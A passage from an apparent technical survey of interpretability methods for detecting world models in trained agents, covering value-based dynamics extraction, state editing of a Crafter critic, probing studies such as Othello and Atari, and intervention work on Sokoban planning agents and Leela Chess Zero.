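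The paper suggests that an agent trained on goals about a few variables tends to encode accurate dynamics for all the variables those few depend on. This fits the theory in the case of speed, because a car's speed determines its next position, so values based on position must take speed into account. The same reasoning does not apply to a variable like wall colour, which has no effect on any reward.

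### What the researcher supplies

An extracted model combines the agent's values with the researcher's assumptions, and the experiments don't fully separate the two.

Some of the assumptions concern the state. In Reacher, the researchers specified the four variables the model would predict, the joint angles and speeds, and chose the range of states on which to fit it. They therefore needed the agent's values only to recover how those variables change, not to identify which variables the world contains. Recovering a model from an agent that learned from camera images would be harder, and the paper leaves partially observed environments to future work.

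The researchers also knew the exact reward function for every goal. They used it to locate each goal and to turn the agent's values into equations about the next state. With the wrong reward function, the same Q-values would generally yield different dynamics. The rewards may be unknown for an agent that someone else trained.

The form of the fitted model may contribute most to its accuracy. In Reacher and MountainCar, the model predicts the next state as the current state plus a correction that starts close to zero. This is sensible for physical systems, but it gives good predictions before any information from the agent is used. In MountainCar, the position changes by at most 0.07 per step on a track 1.8 units long. If "normalised" means divided by the variance of the next state, a model that predicted no movement would have an error of about 0.006 for position, roughly the same as the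 extracted model's 0.0067.

The planning results are better evidence, because nobody could plan a way up the hill with a model in which the car never moves. Another good sign is that, among 42 network designs of different sizes tested in Reacher, those that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The extraction method was the same each time, so if the accuracy had come only from its assumptions, weak agents should have yielded equally good models.

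The near-identical models in MountainCar are harder to interpret. The two agents may have learned the same dynamics, or the models may match because they share a form, a starting point and a fitting procedure. The models agree with each other much better than with the car's true dynamics, so they share most of their errors, which could come from the agents or from the extraction. Extracting a model from exact Q-values would show how much error the procedure itself adds.

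The assumption of small changes is especially misleading for things that don't affect the agent's values, such as the colour of a room's walls. The Q-values don't determine how the colour changes, so a model of the form "current state plus a small change" would predict that white walls stay white. This prediction would match the real room and seem to show that the agent had learned it, although it came entirely from the researcher's assumption.

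### Editing the state and comparing values

P-learning requires Q-values for several goals, but many agents have no Q-values and only one goal. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, typically produces a policy and a critic, a network that estimates the value V(s) of each state under that policy. One value per state under a single reward function gives a researcher too few equations to solve for the dynamics, but the researcher can still change part of the state and see how the estimate changes.

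Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses a tenth of a point when its health changes. Many achievements have prerequisites. For example, the player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond.

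Researchers trained a PPO agent for 10 billion steps and recorded 10,000 games. They selected states from these games, edited one or two features while holding everything else fixed, and checked whether the critic ranked the edited states as the game's rules suggest. For the diamond, they compared four versions of each state, with the diamond and the iron pickaxe each present or absent. The version with both should have the highest value.

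The last column below gives the success rate one would expect if the critic's estimates were random and independent.

| Edited features | Expected ranking | States tested | Success rate | Random estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Highest with both | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Highest with both | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Higher when ripe, and so edible | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
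| Visible water, thirst, health | Water adds most when the player is thirsty and weak | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
| Visible cows, hunger, health | Cows add most when the player is hungry and weak | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

These rates are far above chance, but some of the tests are stronger evidence than others. A critic that added one bonus for a visible diamond and another for an iron pickaxe would also rank the state with both highest, without linking the two. Naderi and colleagues partly address this with their finding that extra items usually lower the critic's estimate. If a pickaxe lowers the value in general but raises it next to a diamond, the critic must be combining the two features. A direct test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the player has the pickaxe than when the player doesn't.

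The tests with water and cows do make this kind of comparison. A critic with a fixed bonus for visible water would add the same amount whether or not the player was thirsty, so it would fail these tests. Most of the failures involved health instead of thirst. At low health, water added more value if the player was thirsty than if it had just drunk, and this held in 98.5 per cent of states. For a thirsty player, water added more value at low health than at full health in only 85.6 per cent of states.

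### Inventory as a measure of progress

The critic's estimates start high and fall towards zero as the game goes on. This is correct, since each achievement is rewarded only once, but the agent has no memory of what it has already done. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was relying on the player's inventory, because a player who carries a stone pickaxe must already have been rewarded for making one.

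To test this, they swapped the inventories of one early state and one late state from each game. In 89.1 per cent of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes. The critic therefore uses the player's inventory as a sign of how much reward is left.

This inference is sensible in ordinary play, but it can hide other things the critic has learned. The critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe, even though a player needs the pickaxe to collect stone. The value is lower because the extra item suggests that the player has fewer points left to earn. The agent still collects stone in practically every game, so a failed ranking test doesn't show that an agent has failed to learn the rule.

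### From rankings to a world model

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, but their rankings support the narrower claim that it distinguishes between situations that differ in how much reward will follow. The critic could learn that a diamond in front of a player with an iron pickaxe usually precedes a point, without representing that mining removes the diamond from the map and adds it to the inventory. The rankings don't give a probability for any next state or compare the effects of different actions.

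The choice of states limits the claim further. For diamonds, iron and ripe plants, the researchers used the last state before the agent first collected the item, when the reward was one action away. They didn't test whether the critic's value estimates reflect that a distant diamond is reachable, or what the player must do first to get it. They also replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which is a useful material too. All the results come from one training run.

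The policy, not the critic, chooses the agent's actions, although PPO uses the critic's estimates to improve the policy during training. In 69 per cent of the recorded games, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, whereas starving costs points as health falls. The critic's estimate was negative in 72 per cent of the states immediately before the agent did this, so the agent's actions were often consistent with the critic's estimates. But the researchers edited states only to see how those estimates changed, and didn't test whether the same edits changed the agent's actions.

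## Reading the state of the world from activations with probes

A network may hold facts that never affect its outputs, such as its choices and value estimates. A researcher who can record the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input, can look for such facts directly. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact about the world from those activations. Probes usually target the current state of the world, so a successful probe is evidence that the network represents that state, but not yet that it has a world model.

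### Training and scoring a probe

To test whether an agent's network encodes the humidity of a room, a researcher can run the agent for many hours and record, at each step, the true humidity and the activations of one layer, as a list of numbers h. A linear probe predicts the humidity as a weighted sum, w·h + c. Training finds the weights w and constant c that minimize the squared error, and leaves the agent's own weights fixed. If the fact has only a few possible values, such as "dry" and "humid", the probe calculates one weighted sum for each value and converts the sums into probabilities. A non-linear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one layer of intermediate units between the activations and the prediction.

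The researcher then tests the probe on data it wasn't trained on. The score is usually accuracy for discrete facts and R² for continuous ones. R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that does only as well as guessing the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R².

A probe's accuracy is misleading when one value of the variable it predicts is much more common than the others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes policies trained by reinforcement learning, therefore also reports (accuracy − m)/(1 − m), where m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. If an agent keeps a room warm 95 per cent of the time, a probe that predicts whether the room is warm with 97 per cent accuracy scores only 0.4. Since the agent's behaviour determines which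 states are common, the paper also probes the network during random play.

### What a score has to beat

A probe can score well on a trained network's activations just because they retain information from the input, since even random weights preserve much of it. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to the activations of an untrained copy of the network and to the raw input. If either probe scores as well, the original score is not evidence of what the network learned.

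A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags from English, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the gap between accuracy on the part-of-speech task and accuracy on the control task.

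| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is barely more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, and it learns random tags almost as well. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably help.

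Selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe. To memorise random tags, a probe must identify each word from its activations, and some layers make that easier than others. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues more generally that random tags don't guarantee that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The method is still standard despite this objection, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends it.

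Probing an agent requires a different control, because the state of an agent's world usually resembles its state a moment earlier. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between episodes, so the control labels change at a realistic pace but no longer match what the network received. On a task where a network must track whether a count is odd or even, the accuracy of control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent, while that of the real probes reached almost 100 per cent.

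Because of the same resemblance, if a researcher assigns video frames at random to training and testing, most test frames have a near-copy in the training set. Holding out whole episodes is safer, and holding out unfamiliar situations is safer still. *ALER* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning agent with an external memory, fits probes in mazes of length 20 and then tests them in longer ones.

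### Usable information

Suppose two units in a network each take the value 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the air is humid exactly when the two values differ. Neither unit is informative alone, but together they determine the humidity, so they contain one bit of information about it. An MLP probe can recover the whole bit, but a linear probe can't, because no weighted sum of the two values separates the cases where they differ from the cases where they match.

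Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a decoder can do. Let V be a class of decoders, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any decoder f in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, where f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that don't receive X. The usable information is the difference:

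I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

In the example, the usable information is zero bits if V contains only linear decoders and one bit if it also contains suitable MLPs. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors whose errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, it reduces to R² multiplied by the variance of Y. A linear probe's R² therefore measures the information usable by linear decoders.

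Processing can't increase the total information that a signal carries about the world, but it can increase the usable part. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader until somebody decrypts them. If a later layer had a unit that was 1 whenever the first two units differed, the information usable by a linear probe would rise from zero bits to one, although the layer had received no new information. A probe score that improves from layer to layer may reflect this reorganisation.

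Allowing every decoder is impractical because a richer class of decoders needs more data to avoid fitting noise. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the decoder class V.

### Why the recovery theorems do not guarantee a readable model

Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines the transition function. The theorem doesn't imply that a probe can find that function in the agent's activations.

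The algorithm infers the 0.35 chance that heating works from the value of k at which the agent's choice switches. At k = 6, the agent's activations need only produce the choice "more than 6". They need not encode 0.35 at this or any other k. If the agent were a lookup table, each choice would be in a separate entry, and the probability could be found only by comparing entries. The theorem applies to the whole table, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe, which reads only the entry in use, will find the probability.

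It is also hard to train a probe to find a transition probability. In a room where heating always works with probability 0.35, every training label would be 0.35, and a probe could score perfectly by ignoring the activations. Using many states with different probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a probe that can identify the state can memorise the right probability for each one, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised random tags. The researcher would have to vary the dynamics, for example by placing one agent in many rooms with different heaters, and then test the probe on rooms left out of its training.

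Wentworth's and Nayebi's theorems are closer to what a probe reads because they concern what an agent stores at one moment. If two histories require different actions later, the agent's memory must differ between them. But any difference in activations meets this requirement. The distinction may be spread across several layers, or may depend on whether the activations of two units match.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which studies transformers in games of chance, gives a reason to expect networks to store beliefs linearly. The probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the possible current states. If the air is humid with probability 0.6, and heating works with probability 0.4 in humid air and 0.8 in dry air, then it works with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. A network that stored its beliefs linearly could compute such sums easily. But a network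 with several layers could store them in another form and convert them later, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks store beliefs linearly.

### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only the lists of moves from 20 million random games, without the board or the rules. The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained one. It was still accurate when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

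They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. The best MLP probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network and more than 25 per cent of the time on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of human championship games, predicted illegal moves more often (5.2 per cent of the time), and MLP probes read its board less accurately, with an error of at least 9.4 per cent.

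Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75 per cent with "black", "white" and "empty".

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A linear probe can't test whether these two facts agree, which is also why it failed on the two units above. The figure of 75 per cent fits this explanation. On average, about half the squares are empty during a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about three-quarters of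 the time.

The linear probes therefore scored poorly in 2022 because of the researchers' labels, not because the representation was missing or complicated. If they had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the network didn't track the board at all.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism. The probes recover less than that because they read only the current board, not how a move would change it. The network also isn't an agent in the usual sense, since its training rewarded all legal moves equally and never rewarded winning.

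### Networks that predict Atari games

Some reinforcement learning systems contain a network trained explicitly to predict what happens next, so that an agent can practise on its predictions. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (March 2026), Zhang probed two of these networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, neither of which is a policy. IRIS compresses each video game frame into 16 symbols and uses a transformer to predict the symbols that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image step by step.

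Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each from the games Breakout and Pong and read the objects' true positions from each game's memory. The table gives the R² at the best layer for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
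| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of learning, because raw pixels do just as well. The results for the ball are more informative. The pixels must contain the ball's position, since anyone watching the screen can see it, but the pixel probe fitted noise in its training frames and did worse than guessing the average (R² of −1.31). Even on shuffled labels, where there was nothing to learn, R² was about −0.5 instead of 0. The comparison therefore shows that the two networks put the ball's position into a more usable form, not that they have more information about it than the pixels do.

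In IRIS, most of this reorganisation happens before any prediction. Probing the component that compresses a single frame already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Predicting where the ball will go also requires its speed and direction, and Zhang notes that single-frame probes may miss what the transformer encodes over time. The experiment is good evidence that IRIS represents the state, but provides little evidence about the dynamics.

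In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball had an R² of −0.27 and an MLP probe had 0.91. In Pong, where the screen is simpler, linear probes for the ball reached an R² of at least 0.97 at the best layer of each network.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Under Wentworth's theorem, an optimal agent's memory must distinguish different posteriors, but it need not record their probabilities or encode similar posteriors in similar ways. Probes can test whether trained networks do either.

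Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the model's probabilities can keep a belief η, a list of the probabilities of the hidden states, and update it after each symbol x:

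η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They then fitted a linear probe from the 64 activations of its last layer to the three probabilities, and the probe's output reproduced the fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled these probabilities among the inputs, the output collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe could not have produced the fractal by itself.

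In Mess3, however, the belief can be calculated from the next-symbol probabilities, which the network has to output anyway, so a probe might find the belief even if the network represented only those probabilities. A second process rules out this explanation. It emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't affect the odds of the second, but an observer must remember it to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

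Shai and colleagues couldn't read the beliefs about this second process from the last layer, only from the activations of all layers combined. A network's last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol, as long as earlier layers keep them for later use.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues repeated the test on six openly available language models that had not been trained on such processes. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

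Part of that score doesn't depend on the processes' long-range structure. When the prompts contained only short-range patterns, or none, probes could still predict beliefs calculated from the last few letters surprisingly well. For most processes, probes did better with the full sequences, by roughly the margin that theory predicts. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also predicted beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did. In a third, this held for about half the versions in most models, and in the fourth, Mess3, a linear probe can't distinguish beliefs from next-letter probabilities. Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that the models predicted almost optimally, and they acknowledge that the models may represent some other feature from which beliefs happen to be readable.

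In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers planted a variable with eight values in generated prose. A network trained on the prose encoded a noisy version of the correct posterior. A control network without that training did not, but a probe on the control's activations could still guess the variable's current value better than chance, because ordinary text contains the same features.

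A network that tracks several hidden things can save space by storing separate beliefs. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict two simulated agents that respond to each other. If each agent has three internal states and the second has three actions, a joint belief about all of these takes 26 numbers, while separate beliefs take 10. Linear probes recovered the separate beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

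These networks encode how similar two posteriors are and not just that they differ, which is more than Wentworth's theorem requires. But they are predictors, so they have to keep whatever helps predict later symbols, while an agent trained on reward has to keep only what affects its reward.

### Networks that act

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied agents trained by Q-learning. In their T-maze, the agent must remember a sign at the start that shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. They used a neural network to estimate the mutual information between the agent's memory and the correct belief, rather than fitting a linear probe. Mutual information reflects almost any kind of dependence, not only linear dependence.

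With a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 102 situations, so knowing exactly which one it is in takes 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 achieved the highest return. One bit is enough to choose the correct turn if the agent can recognise the junction. But the Q-values also depend on the distance to the treasure, so an agent that learns accurate values must also track its position. These results fit the prediction that learning values requires more distinctions than choosing actions.

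The agent in *ALER* has to remember a cue and apply rules to it, such as turning the opposite way. In a version that combines three rules, a probe of the agent's external memory recovered the original cue with 85 per cent accuracy at the junctions. A probe of the input to its policy recovered the correct turn with only 64 per cent accuracy. The agent evidently often kept the cue without working out which way to turn.

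When the researchers fitted and tested the probe only on successful episodes, its accuracy for the correct turn rose to 89 per cent. Some rise was inevitable, because the agent takes the correct turn in a successful episode, so the input to its policy must contain that turn. The lower figure is better evidence of how well the agent tracks the rules.

Probes have had mixed success with other networks that imitate or generate actions. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports results from linear probes of a transformer trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid. The probes identified the current subgoal, which the recordings don't state, with about 30 per cent accuracy in early layers and 50 per cent from the middle layers onwards.

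*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models that navigate grids. Linear probes reconstructed the contents of the cells with only 39.1 per cent accuracy, and MLP probes did better. The reconstructed maps were coarse. The probes found 83 to 99 per cent of goals, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. The researchers infer that the models encode the map non-linearly. The Othello results suggest that a linear probe might instead work with different labels, such as positions relative to the agent.

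### Facts the agent does not use

A successful probe shows that a fact is available in the activations, but the agent may not act on it. Networks often carry information the task doesn't require. In one version of the T-maze, Lambrechts and colleagues added four irrelevant variables that drifted randomly. The agents' memory lost information about these variables during training, but still contained more information about them than about the maze.

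Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether probes could recover information from a network and whether the network used it. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, they trained small transformers to predict sequences whose hidden state had two parts, then to choose actions with a reward that depended on only one part. They measured use by comparing the network's choices after histories that differed only in the part irrelevant to the reward. After training on examples from a demonstrator who ignored the irrelevant part, probes recovered that part's effect on the next symbol 98 per cent as well as before, but its influence on the network's choices fell to 15 per cent of its original level.

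The same gap appears in language model agents. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how good each available action was. On a grid, the probes predicted the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map revealed so far, and on shopping websites they predicted the average result of 40 simulated continuations. The paper compared the probes' rankings with the agents' choices and concluded that the agents represent the value of actions, but that this representation doesn't determine what they do. Judging these agents by the probes alone would therefore overestimate how well they choose actions.

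*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board from a single-layer Othello network, but that editing this representation doesn't change the network's moves as it does in larger networks. Kim lists using probes as evidence of planning among the common mistakes in evaluating world models.

### Facts the probe does not find

A failed probe is weak evidence that a fact is absent from the network. The label may have the wrong form, as in Othello, or the fact may be in another layer, as in Shai and colleagues' second process. Degrees can also be the wrong label for an angle. The directions 1° and 359° are almost the same, but the numbers are far apart, so a linear probe for degrees may fail on a network that represents direction well. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) avoids this problem by training separate probes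 for the sine and cosine of each angle.

A probe can also miss a fact because of the way it was fitted. Many researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise. If a network encodes a fact in very small differences between activations, the probe needs large weights to read it, and the penalty discourages them. Li, Zheng and colleagues showed this by shrinking one part of a representation to 3 per cent of its size and adjusting the readout to compensate. An ordinary linear probe recovered that part as well as before, with an R² of 0.954, while the R² of a ridge probe fell to 0.139.

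A negative result is more convincing if the same procedure finds the fact in a network known to contain it. For humidity, one could train a copy of the agent that also has to report the humidity, and check that the probe succeeds there. If the probe fails on the original agent at every layer, with several forms of the label and both linear and MLP versions, the more likely explanation is that the agent doesn't encode humidity. Even then, the agent might encode it in a form that none of those probes can read.

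## Testing by intervention and circuit analysis whether the agent uses a model

To find out whether an agent acts on a fact that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the agent's representation of that fact without changing the world. Suppose a probe reads "cold" from the activations of an agent that is heating a cold room. The researcher replaces those activations with ones recorded in a warm room, while the agent's sensors still report cold. If the agent switches the heater off, it was acting on that representation. If it keeps heating, it gets the temperature from somewhere else, perhaps a second copy in another layer.

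In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the agent into another. They can also add a chosen vector to the activations (steering) or set some of them to zero (ablation). Ablation shows only that the agent needed a component. Patching and steering can test the more specific prediction that the agent will act as if the world had changed in a particular way. Both methods test the agent's memory together with the rule that turns it into actions, and identical memories can lead to different actions. Any large disturbance can ruin a policy, so the edit should produce the predicted behaviour more often than a random edit of the same size.

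### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC agents, which play the game well although they have no explicit world model. A DRC agent's memory is a grid that matches the board. In the version described here, it holds 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and the network makes three updates to it, called ticks, before every move. DRC agents solve more levels when they get extra ticks, which suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

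Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these agents. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that the agent would track two concepts for every square:

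- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct labels come from watching the rest of the episode, so they describe the agent's later behaviour and its effects.

The researchers trained linear probes that took only the 32 numbers at a single square as input. With 160 weights each, the probes are too small to compute Sokoban routes by themselves. They predicted both concepts much better than probes of the raw board did. Adding the neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions from the agent's memory, so the agent evidently stores its plan for a square at that square.

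The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent starts with a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks per episode. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks. This is consistent with an agent refining a plan, but any computation that settles gradually on an answer would show a similar trend.

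The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. To intervene, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested the agent's own path in 200 levels and the path of a box in another 200. For comparison, they used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

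| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often for the agent's path. Their success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across sets of random vectors, so some sets must have diverted the agent quite reliably. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's vectors worked four times out of five and random vectors almost never worked.

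The plans also develop during training alongside the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read the two concepts, the more additional levels the agent solved when given that extra computation.

They recovered a plan rather than a transition function. The agent could hardly form such plans without some way of predicting where a pushed box will go. But the probes read only the consequences of moves the agent plans to make, and the edits changed its plans, not its predictions of how boxes move. A researcher could not use these results to look up what would happen if the agent pushed a box in a direction it had not planned.

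### How the agent extends a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to the dynamics by studying the weights of another DRC agent. They inspected its 96 channels by hand. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, viewed across all squares as a map of the board. They found parts of the plan in 59 of the channels, which they call path channels. For example, high activation in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will move right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others later ones, which lets the agent plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

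To test these labels, they erased the information that selected channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly selected path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it had chosen. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for vectors from a probe. For the agent's own movement, the channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time and the probe 20.7 per cent. The researchers explain that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the agent-movement channels worked less often than editing the box channels because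 the agent-movement channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

The convolution kernels encode the rule for extending a plan. They are small grids of weights, the same everywhere on the board, that determine how activation at one square affects nearby squares at the next update. Suppose a box is in column 3 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The input first activates the "right" channel at the box and in column 5, just before the target. One kernel then spreads activation right from column 3, and another spreads it left from column 5, until the two meet in column 4. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a route can turn. Their weights are smaller, so the agent tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

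Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a route from growing through them. The extension kernels also spread negative values, so a dead end gradually erases the route that led to it and leaves room for an alternative. When there are two routes for the same box, their channels suppress each other until only one route remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that cause this suppression left both routes active.

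Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to change what the agent could do. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where routes are short. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong stabilised longer routes and allowed the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other agents they had trained separately.

These kernels encode some of the game's dynamics, including that pushing a box to the right moves it one square right and, through their negative values, that a box can't enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model, which seems fair. A complete model would also need to include, for example, that the agent must stand behind a box to push it. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

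The rule's location in the weights helps explain why probes of activations had not found it. A push has the same effect in every level, so a network can store that effect in its weights without ever representing it in its activations.

The path channels also don't record the length of a route, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every step. The agent usually prefers short routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. Somebody who read the channels as value estimates would therefore misjudge what the agent had computed about the step penalty.

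### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally searches through many future positions before it moves. Its policy network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. The network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network considers later moves without the external search. The study uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network does not. In each puzzle's best line of play, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up, called the third move.

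For each puzzle they made a small change to the board that affected Leela but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

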